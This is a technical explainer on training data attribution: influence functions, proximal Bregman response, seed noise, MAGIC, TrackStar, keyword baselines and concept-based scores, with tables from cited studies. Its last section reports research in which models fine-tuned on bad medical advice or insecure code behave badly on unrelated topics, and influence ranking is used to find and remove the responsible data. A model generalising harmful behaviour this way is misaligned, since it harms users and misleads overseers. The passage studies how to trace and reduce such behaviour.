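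$$D_j(f, \hat f) = L(f, y_j) - L(\hat f, y_j) - \nabla L(\hat f, y_j)^\top (f - \hat f).$$

$D_j$ is how much the loss at the new outputs exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs. It is zero if the outputs stay the same, and it is never negative because cross-entropy and squared error are convex in the outputs. With cross-entropy, the label cancels out and $D_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities.

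The function describes how the model would change if it had to do worse on example $i$ while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. Without the middle term, $\hat\theta$ would already be the solution, even if training had stopped early, so the change does not include the effect of further training.

Damped influence follows from two approximations. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, the average divergence is again about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, and the loss on example $i$ changes by about $g_i^\top\Delta$. The problem is then to minimize

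$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top(F+\lambda I)\,\Delta - \tfrac1n\,g_i^\top\Delta,$$

which gives $\Delta = \tfrac1n(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$. The test loss rises by $\tfrac1n\,g_{\text{test}}^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$, which is the usual influence estimate with damping and the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian.

To test the estimate, Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST. For each network, they removed 20 random training images, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes measured after retraining from scratch, after continuing from the trained parameters, and after minimizing the proximal Bregman objective. The table gives the linear correlations.

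| Network | From scratch | From trained parameters | Proximal Bregman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence correlated weakly with the results of either kind of retraining but strongly with the proximal Bregman response. A few large changes can produce a high linear correlation, but a ranked list depends on the order of all the changes. The rank correlations with the proximal Bregman response were lower for some networks, at 0.77 for VGG13, 0.76 for ResNet-20 and 0.52 for LeNet.

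Basu and colleagues got somewhat better results with continued training, probably in part because they removed the most influential images. Removing a random image usually has a tiny effect, which side effects easily hide.

Bae and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement comes from training for longer. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the results. For perceptrons, the correlation with influence rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. A comparison that uses continued training as the reference therefore also needs a run that continues training on the full data.

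The proximal Bregman response is a convenient reference for testing damped influence, but it isn't independent of that method, because Bae and colleagues built it from the same assumptions, including the value of $\lambda$. Close agreement between the two shows that the linear approximation and the solver work, but not that users want to know what would happen to a model that must keep its old predictions.

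### Noise from the random seed

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect of removing an example could fail to predict a particular retrained network, because training is random. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this randomness in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on 150 MNIST digits from three classes, and another on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. With sets this small, they could remove each training example in turn and repeat the training ten times, varying either the initial parameters or the batch order. They kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with the example and 50 without it.

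For each pair of training example and test example, they tested whether the mean effect differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values. If an effect were only noise, a well-calibrated test would give a p-value of 0.5 on average.

| Data and source of randomness | Retraining | Influence | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
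| MNIST, batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The test treats all 2,500 pairings of the two sets of 50 models as independent, which they aren't, so only the rough size of these values is informative. On the photographs, noise hid the effect of removing most single examples. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for the rare pairs of training and test examples where the effect of removal stands out from the noise. Those pairs were easier to find when only the batch order varied.

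Grad-Cos was the most stable score across seeds, but that doesn't show it is accurate. Much of the score depends on the labels, which don't change with the seed. A score that depended only on the labels would be even more stable.

Noise also limits how high a measured correlation can be. Suppose a method predicts the average effect of every removal perfectly, and seed noise has the same variance as those effects. With one retraining run per removal, the correlation would be 0.71, and averaging ten runs would raise it to 0.95. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that noise is correlated across test examples because they all share the same retrained models. This limits how much using more test examples helps. The scores are also noisy, and researchers often reduce this noise by averaging over several trained models.

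*Distributional Training Data Attribution* includes the randomness of training in its definition of influence. Training draws a model from a probability distribution that depends on the data, and the influence of an example is the difference between the distributions with and without it. One can compare their means or variances, or compute the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence changed the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models vary much more. A different example shifted the mean most. *f-INE* also compares two distributions, using a hypothesis test on gradient dot products computed with and without the example.

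The distributional paper also derives influence functions without assuming a convex loss. It follows the sensitivity $r$ of the parameters to a training example's weight through each step of gradient descent. If every step used the full data and the Hessian and gradient stayed constant, the sensitivity would follow

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\,(H r_t - g_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It stops changing when $Hr = g_i$, so that $r = H^{-1}g_i$. Long training thus carries out the same kind of iteration as LiSSA. The convergence depends on the curvature, however. Along a direction of negative curvature, $r$ grows at every step.

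### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the training steps instead of assuming a constant Hessian. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the batches, so the same data always produce the same model. It then estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data, without noise from the random seed.

They evaluated it with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses over many random subsets of the training data. When they removed 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 at a time, the score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while other methods did no better than guessing. The score fell when they removed more of the data,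 up to 20 per cent, because a derivative is most accurate for small changes.

The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, since the existing methods don't use the fixed batch order that determines the answer. Removing 1 per cent of the data also means removing 500 photographs, so the result doesn't directly establish accuracy for one photograph. Still, it shows that a linear prediction can work in a deep network if one differentiates the right training process. Each test example requires three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and ordinary training often isn't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial training steps often make the rest smooth enough, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

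Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC can fail over a long training run. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative that MAGIC carries backwards through the run grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45 per cent compounds to a factor of roughly $10^{59}$. The largest value a standard 32-bit number can hold is about $10^{38}$, so almost 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but the datamodeling scores were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, neither significantly above zero.

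The method worked over shorter stretches of training. Lee and colleagues attributed four stretches of 100 steps each in a model with 152 million parameters, and the median score was at least 0.86 in each. A dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same removals. But the method's rankings of individual blocks of text hardly carried over to runs with another seed, batch size or optimizer (correlations between −0.01 and 0.09). Only patterns across whole types of data carried over, such as the large effects of worked arithmetic examples. An accurate explanation of one trained model can therefore be wrong for another model trained on the same data.

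### Choosing the counterfactual

Some disagreement between scores remains even without seed noise or approximation error. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* argues that a score has a definite meaning only once we specify the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and how that change produces a new model. The paper tests this on FashionMNIST using logistic regression with a squared penalty, which has a single optimum and allows nearly exact calculations.

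Changing any of the three choices could change the ranking. Ranking by the test example's loss gave significantly different results from ranking by the model's output for the class. Removing an example also gave significantly different results from increasing its weight. The response to one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the response given by the inverse Hessian, although both started from the same model and used the same loss. Five gradient steps gave almost the same ranking as one. Grad-Dot approximates the effect of a single step, so it can estimate that effect accurately and still be a poor estimate of the effect of full retraining.

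Whether to keep the random seed fixed or average over seeds when retraining depends on who is asking. A person affected by a decision wants to know about the model that made it, so the seed should stay fixed. A developer deciding which data to collect for the next model needs an average over seeds. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a case where keeping the other data fixed is the wrong comparison. If a learner's actions determine what data it collects, removing one example also changes the examples that come later.

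### Errors in a ratio

As the linear regression showed, errors in the numerator and denominator of relative influence can cancel. Both depend on the same Hessian, so if every curvature estimate is too high by the same factor, the two relative scores still rank the training examples in the same order. If the curvature errors differ between directions, they may cancel for one example and compound for another.

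In the earlier two-parameter model, $H$ has diagonal entries 4 and 1, and the test gradient is $(2, 1)$. Suppose the estimated curvature of the second parameter is 0.5 instead of 1. The table compares the outlier B, whose gradient is $(-1, 6)$, with a training example C, whose gradient is $(1.6, -0.3)$.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Correct influence | 5.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimated influence | 11.50 | 0.20 |
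| Correct θ-relative influence | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Estimated θ-relative influence | 0.96 | 0.28 |

B's influence and parameter change both double, so their ratio barely changes. For C, the two parameters have opposite effects on the test loss. Exaggerating the change in the second parameter reduces C's influence and makes its overall parameter change larger, so relative influence falls by a larger factor than influence does. C should rank above B but ends up far below it. If the estimated curvature were 0.25, C's influence would be negative, which is the wrong sign, and dividing by a positive number would not correct it.

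Checking whether a relative score is accurate therefore requires more than the change in test loss after removal. For θ-relative influence, we need to divide the actual change in test loss by the actual distance the parameters moved, and compare this ratio with the score for many training examples. For ℓ-relative influence, the divisor is the typical size of the change in loss across the data. Barshan and colleagues measured the quantities in both ratios after retraining a logistic regression, but reported only the average of each quantity.

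In small networks trained on the Iris dataset, Basu and colleagues compared the length of the estimated parameter change, which is the denominator of θ-relative influence, with the distance the parameters moved after retraining. The two differed much more without weight decay, and their correlation fell as the networks got deeper, especially beyond five layers. So the denominator can be unreliable in the same networks as the numerator, but these results don't show whether their errors cancel in the ratio. Bae and colleagues cite relative influence but don't test it. None of these three studies checked the ratio on a deep network.

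Retraining from scratch would be a poor way to check the relative scores. Two networks trained from different random initial parameters usually end up far apart whichever example is missing, so the distance between them mostly reflects the random seed. The proximal Bregman response is a more suitable reference because it gives both a change in test loss and a parameter change for the same removal. Its objective also penalizes parameter movement and changes in the predictions, the two quantities that the relative scores are designed to limit.

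### Usefulness without accurate prediction

One defence of influence scores is that many of their uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require predicting the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave a tenth of their MNIST training images random labels and ranked all the images by self-influence under the proximal Bregman response. Inspecting the top 20 per cent found over 80 per cent of the wrong labels, and ordinary influence estimates also helped.

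*From Reweighting to Rewriting* gives stronger evidence for this defence. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, ranked the training examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, and selected 2.5 per cent of the examples from either end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But when the researchers replaced only the answers with refusals, the models consistently declined more often, and the effect was larger than when they changed random examples in the same way.

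The scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they didn't predict the effect of deleting examples. This doesn't show that they correctly explain why the original model behaved as it did. Giving an example a new answer changes its gradient, and the paper warns against treating rewriting as a test of the influence estimate. A rewritten example might help teach a model to refuse even if the original version had taught the model nothing about refusing.

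Influence scores that are not meant to predict the effect of retraining need another test that they could fail. If they are used to find label errors, the test could be the share of errors among the highest-ranked examples. If they are used to choose examples to rewrite, it could be how much more rewriting those examples helps than rewriting random ones. Scores meant only to describe small changes around the current model could be compared with the proximal Bregman response.

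## Influence and normalised influence in language models

In a language model, a training example is a passage of text, and a test example is a prompt with its completion. No class label determines which passages count as similar. Two passages may share words, a topic, a fact or a procedure, and any of these can make their loss gradients more alike. Most experiments use facts, because one can check whether a passage states a fact. In these experiments, scaling gradients to unit length helps a great deal. Keyword search still finds more passages that state the fact, but the passages found using gradient-based scores change the model's answer more.

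### Comparing texts token by token

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss on a training passage with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the sum

$$\ell(z; \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta).$$

For a test example, the sum covers only the tokens of the completion. If the prompt is "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and the completion is "USA", the score concerns only the probability of "USA".

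Each token thus serves as the label for its own position, and a passage has as many labels as tokens. Take a linear layer with input $a_t$ and output gradient $\delta_t$ at position $t$. The passage's gradient for this layer is the sum of the outer products $\delta_t a_t^\top$, so the dot product of two passages' gradients is

$$\sum_s \sum_t \langle \delta_s, \delta'_t\rangle\,\langle a_s, a'_t\rangle.$$

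Grad-Dot compares every position in one text with every position in the other and adds up the results. A high score can come from one close match or from many weak ones.

Scaling gradients to unit length affects long and short passages differently. Suppose that every token contributes a gradient of length 1, that tokens matching the completion contribute exactly the test gradient, and that the gradients of all other tokens are orthogonal to it and to each other.

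| Passage | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, 1 match | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens, 1 match | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 tokens, 20 matches | 20 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 tokens, 20 matches | 20 | 0.41 |

The cosine no longer rewards a passage for being long, but it favours fragments and repetitive text. Both turn up in the experiments below.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They used EK-FAC on four models and compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response. In summarizing the findings, one later paper emphasizes that larger models relied on passages with a more abstract relation to the completion, while another emphasizes that the scores mostly reflected surface features. Grosse and colleagues warned that the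 patterns varied a lot with model size, and they were unsure whether their conclusions held for the larger model that had written the responses they studied.

### How TrackStar computes its score

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues developed TrackStar to search an entire training corpus (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage.

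TrackStar starts with the loss gradient $g$ for all parameters except the token embeddings. It divides each entry by the square root of that parameter's average squared gradient, which the Adafactor optimizer already tracks during training. This keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. A random projection $P$ then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 TB.

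The next step multiplies the compressed gradient by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a matrix of second moments of the compressed gradients that stands in for the Hessian. If $V$ is the diagonal matrix of average squared gradients, the vector is now

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, V^{-1/2} g(z).$$

Finally, TrackStar scales each vector to length 1 and takes the dot product of the test and training vectors. Writing $M = V^{-1/2} P^\top R^{-1} P\, V^{-1/2}$, the score is

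$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top M g_i}{\sqrt{g_{\text{test}}^\top M g_{\text{test}}}\,\sqrt{g_i^\top M g_i}}.$$

This is the ℓ-relative cosine with $M$ in place of $F^{-1}$. Chang and colleagues describe scaling to unit length as equivalent to ℓ-relative influence. Their reason for it, which Barshan and colleagues also give, is that outliers with long gradients would otherwise rank high for many different prompts.

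How close the two scores are depends on $M$. Without compression, $R$ would be $V^{-1/2}\hat F V^{-1/2}$, where $\hat F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix, and then

$$M = V^{-1/2}\left(V^{1/2}\hat F^{-1} V^{1/2}\right)V^{-1/2} = \hat F^{-1}.$$

The optimizer's correction cancels, so it can affect TrackStar's scores only by changing what the projection keeps. The remaining difference is between the empirical Fisher matrix and $F$. In the empirical Fisher matrix, a passage that the model predicts badly adds apparent curvature along its own gradient, as a mislabelled image does.

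TrackStar also departs from ℓ-relative influence on purpose. Chang and colleagues found that many top-ranked passages merely imitated the template of the prompts. They therefore mixed in second moments from the test prompts:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}},$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.90 or 0.99. This gives less weight to about 1,000 directions that the prompts have in common.

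ℓ-relative influence is derived by limiting the expected squared change in loss over the data. The same algebra suggests that using the mixed matrix, if both its parts are averages, limits this change over a population in which test prompts carry 90 or 99 per cent of the weight. A passage that shifts the answers to all questions about countries would then rank below one that shifts only the answer about Carleton College.

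### What unit length contributes

Chang and colleagues tested each step on 5,415 facts. For every fact, each method ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, and an average of 2.5 of them stated the fact. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first such sentence, so it would be 1 if that sentence always came first. To measure the effect on the model, the researchers took one more training step on each of the top ten sentences separately and recorded the average rise in the probability of the correct answer.

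| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact in top ten | Rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.064 | 11% | 0.35 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.266 | 36% | 0.65 |
| Grad-Cos with $R_{\text{train}}$ | 0.290 | 40% | 0.85 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | 0.90 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.592 | 77% | 0.41 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | – | 0.52 |

Scaling the gradients to unit length quadrupled the mean reciprocal rank. Adding an ordinary curvature matrix after that improved it only slightly. Using both the matrix and the optimizer's correction gave 0.295, about the same as using either alone, which is consistent with the cancellation described above. The matrix that includes the test prompts helped more than the ordinary one.

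Scaling gradients to unit length mattered even more on C4, where passages vary in length up to 2,048 tokens. With the optimizer's correction but no curvature matrix, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003 for the dot product and 0.252 for the cosine. Without this scaling, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages.

On C4, normalizing increased the average rise in the answer's probability from 0.04 to 1.95 percentage points. This effect is more surprising, since normalizing is meant to favour specific effects over large ones. Grad-Dot might have been expected to do best on this test because it approximates the effect of one plain gradient step. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalizing removes noise from the scores. The optimizer may also contribute, since Adafactor can cap the size of an update, which would remove the advantage of a passage with a large gradient.

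Small tests can be misleading here because they may leave out outliers that would rank first for every prompt. TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method that does not scale gradients to unit length, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each fact had only 300 distracting sentences, but 0.001 against all 19.6 million.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

BM25 ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't use the model, so it would fail the model randomization test. Yet it beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, including on C4.

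| Method on C4 | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact in top ten | Rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 52% | 2.11 |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 85% | 0.83 |

The task suits keyword search, because a sentence that states a fact usually names both of the things it relates. But BM25's passages raised the probability of the answer much less than TrackStar's did. On Wikipedia, even the sentences known to state the fact had less effect than TrackStar's top ten. Influence therefore measures whether training on one text would make another more probable, and a passage can do this without stating the fact.

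The passages that TrackStar returned suggest several ways this happens. When asked what Disneyland is named after, the model answered "Walt Disney", and the top passage gave Robert Gerlaw as the source of Gerlaw City's name, which matches the prompt's relation but neither of its names. For a prompt about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For a prompt about Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu. Of all the returned passages, 62 per cent contained at least part of the answer's name, which may simply have made the model more likely to produce that name.

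Others were noise. For a prompt about the language of the word "Présent", which the model wrongly took for English, one passage said repeatedly that an entry was only available in English and a few other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that weak matches add up over such a passage, as they do in the repetitive passage above.

A passage can also have a low score even if it helped the model learn a fact. If the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, sentences that say so have small gradients at the end of training. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason why, for the most common facts, fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. Their extra training step has the same limitation, because it measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage.

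*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) computed EK-FAC influence for two larger Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on 5 million training documents of 512 tokens each. It divided the scores for each question by the information content of the completion, $-\log p$, but did not normalize them for each document. This makes scores comparable across questions but doesn't change how documents rank for each question, so documents with large gradients still have an advantage.

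For 40 factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. These rates are substantial, given that the top 500 is only 0.01 per cent of the documents, but someone who read all 500 would still often miss the answer. Ruis and colleagues chose the questions so that each model answered half of them wrongly, which makes the rates harder to interpret. The rate fell with model size, whereas TrackStar found statements of facts more easily in larger models. Part of the fall may come from the questions, because only 16 of the 40 were the same for both models.

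The 40 reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. Their answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced the answer to one question usually influenced the answers to others of the same type, but this was not true of factual questions. Gradient length alone can't explain this difference, since it would have affected both kinds of question. For most slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that gave the procedure in code or mathematics. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedures rather than stored answers. But questions about the same task also tend to share wording and format, which could explain some of the correlation in influence.

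### Removing the evidence and retraining

To check whether the model had learned anything from highly ranked passages, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with a particular property from the training corpus and retrained the model. If the original model gets a test case right and the retrained model gets it wrong, the removed sentences were probably responsible for the correct answer, and a good score should rank them highly.

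In one study, researchers trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text. They studied four grammatical patterns using pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. They compared Grad-Cos, TrackStar without the optimizer's correction, and K-FAC, all on compressed gradients scaled to unit length. For each pattern, they searched 5 million sentences.

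Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its score for the correct sentence minus its score for the incorrect one, which cancels much of what the pair has in common. The table gives the results for 5.6 billion tokens. For test pairs that only the full model got right, the last three columns show what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the removed property.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy after removal | Grad-Cos | TrackStar | K-FAC |
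|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hurt himself" | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| "not playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "There are few cars" | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |

Of the three scores, K-FAC did best on all four patterns, so a better curvature estimate helped even after scaling to unit length. The study doesn't show how much the scaling helped, because all three scores used it. The keyword search BM25 returned only removed sentences for "himself", matched K-FAC on "Which girls ran?" and did worse than K-FAC on the other two patterns.

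The share for "Which girls ran?" is less certain than the others. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked the filter by hand, 62 per cent of the sentences it picked had the pattern, and it missed 38 per cent of the sentences that had it. Some of the hits and misses in the table may therefore be wrong.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", because both link a pronoun to the boy. The hits usually contained the same key word or words as the test sentence. With K-FAC at 5.6 billion tokens, this was true of 96 per cent of the hits for reflexive pronouns and 99 per cent of those for "Which girls ran?". For expressions like "anymore", 17 per cent of the hits contained a different expression of the same kind, so the similarity was sometimes in grammar rather than wording.

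In the smallest models, at 68 million tokens, removing the sentences with reflexive pronouns raised accuracy on these pronouns from 58 to 62 per cent, so there is no sign that the models had learned the pattern from those sentences. Yet the scores recovered the removed sentences considerably more often in small models than in large ones. For this pattern, at least, the scores seem to find sentences that resemble the test case whether or not the model learned from them.

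Facts were harder. Sindlinger and colleagues took facts from a benchmark, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and kept those whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts in Common Corpus and 3,221 in a separate Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. For each fact that the full model got right, they removed the sentences containing both names, as well as sentences containing only one of them if that name was not too common.

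| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known by the full model | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Facts known after removal | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts only the full model knew | 52 | 261 |
| Facts only the retrained model knew | 30 | 158 |
| Best share of top ten naming both | 35% | 26% |

TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind and Grad-Cos last. Even 26 per cent is far above chance, because sentences about any one fact were a tiny part of the 5 million. But the ground truth is weak. On both corpora, the retrained model gained more than half as many facts as it lost. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of the gains to missing competitors, since a model that has never read about Warsaw won't confuse it with Prague. The two models also saw their training data in different orders, so some facts may have been lost for reasons unrelated to the sentences about them, and no score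 could trace those losses correctly.

BM25 did worse than the gradient-based scores on facts here, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues' result, but the ranking method explains most of the difference. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the words "France" and "Germany", so BM25 scores any sentence about France highly. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. The gradient-based scores gave similar rankings either way for facts, but for "himself" and "anymore" they worked well only with the subtraction. That is a problem in ordinary use, because a user who wants an explanation usually has only one completion and no incorrect version to compare it with.

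The top ten for the Wikipedia facts also show how unit length affects short texts. With K-FAC, 66 per cent of the sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19 per cent contained both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to unit length, which makes one mention count for more when there is little other text. The four-token passage in the example above, with a cosine of 0.50, shows the same effect. This problem differs from the outlier problem that relative influence was meant to solve, and dividing by length makes it worse.

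### Influence on a concept instead of a completion

Normalizing changes how the training example's gradient affects the score, but *Concept Influence* identifies another problem, with the gradient of the test example. A user may want to know why a model flatters people, but the loss gradient depends on what would make one particular flattering reply more probable, including its topic and wording. Training examples that match those details can therefore outrank examples of flattery on another subject, even if all the gradients have the same length.

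*Concept Influence* replaces the loss on the completion with the activation of a concept. The concept is a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, which one can find by training a linear classifier to detect the trait. If $a(x_{\text{test}}; \theta)$ is that layer's activation on the test input, the concept's activation is $v^\top a(x_{\text{test}}; \theta)$. By the same derivation as before, it rises at the rate

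$$-\nabla_\theta\left(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}}; \theta)\right)^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

as training example $i$ gains weight. Only the test vector has changed, so one could still divide by the whitened length of $g_i$. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* keeps the completion but averages its log-probability over 300 prompts, which should also dilute the wording of any one of them.

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data sets containing, for example, bad medical advice or insecure code. Half of each data set was harmless. Training on such harmful examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. The researchers ranked the examples, retrained without the highest-ranked ones, and had another language model rate how "evil" the retrained model was. On all four data sets, removing the examples ranked highest by *Concept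 Influence* reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rating more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence. This test favours a concept-based score because the aim was to reduce a broad trait, and it doesn't show that the method would find the source of a single fact.

The same paper derives two faster scores. Replacing the Hessian with the identity and ignoring how the parameters affect the activations leaves the product of $v$ and the loss gradient at that layer. Comparing the activations for the training response with those for the model's own response to the same prompt approximates this product. The fastest version, Vector Filter, also omits the model's own response and computes only $v^\top a(x_i)$, the strength of the concept in the training text. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while ordinary influence took 1,161 seconds.

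Vector Filter uses no training gradients and doesn't estimate the effect of training, so it measures only resemblance. In many of the tests, the scores that take little compute still did about as well as influence functions at choosing which examples to remove. Vector Filter's weakness is that it can rank text near the top for strongly expressing the concept, even when the model would have written that text anyway and training on it would hardly change the model.
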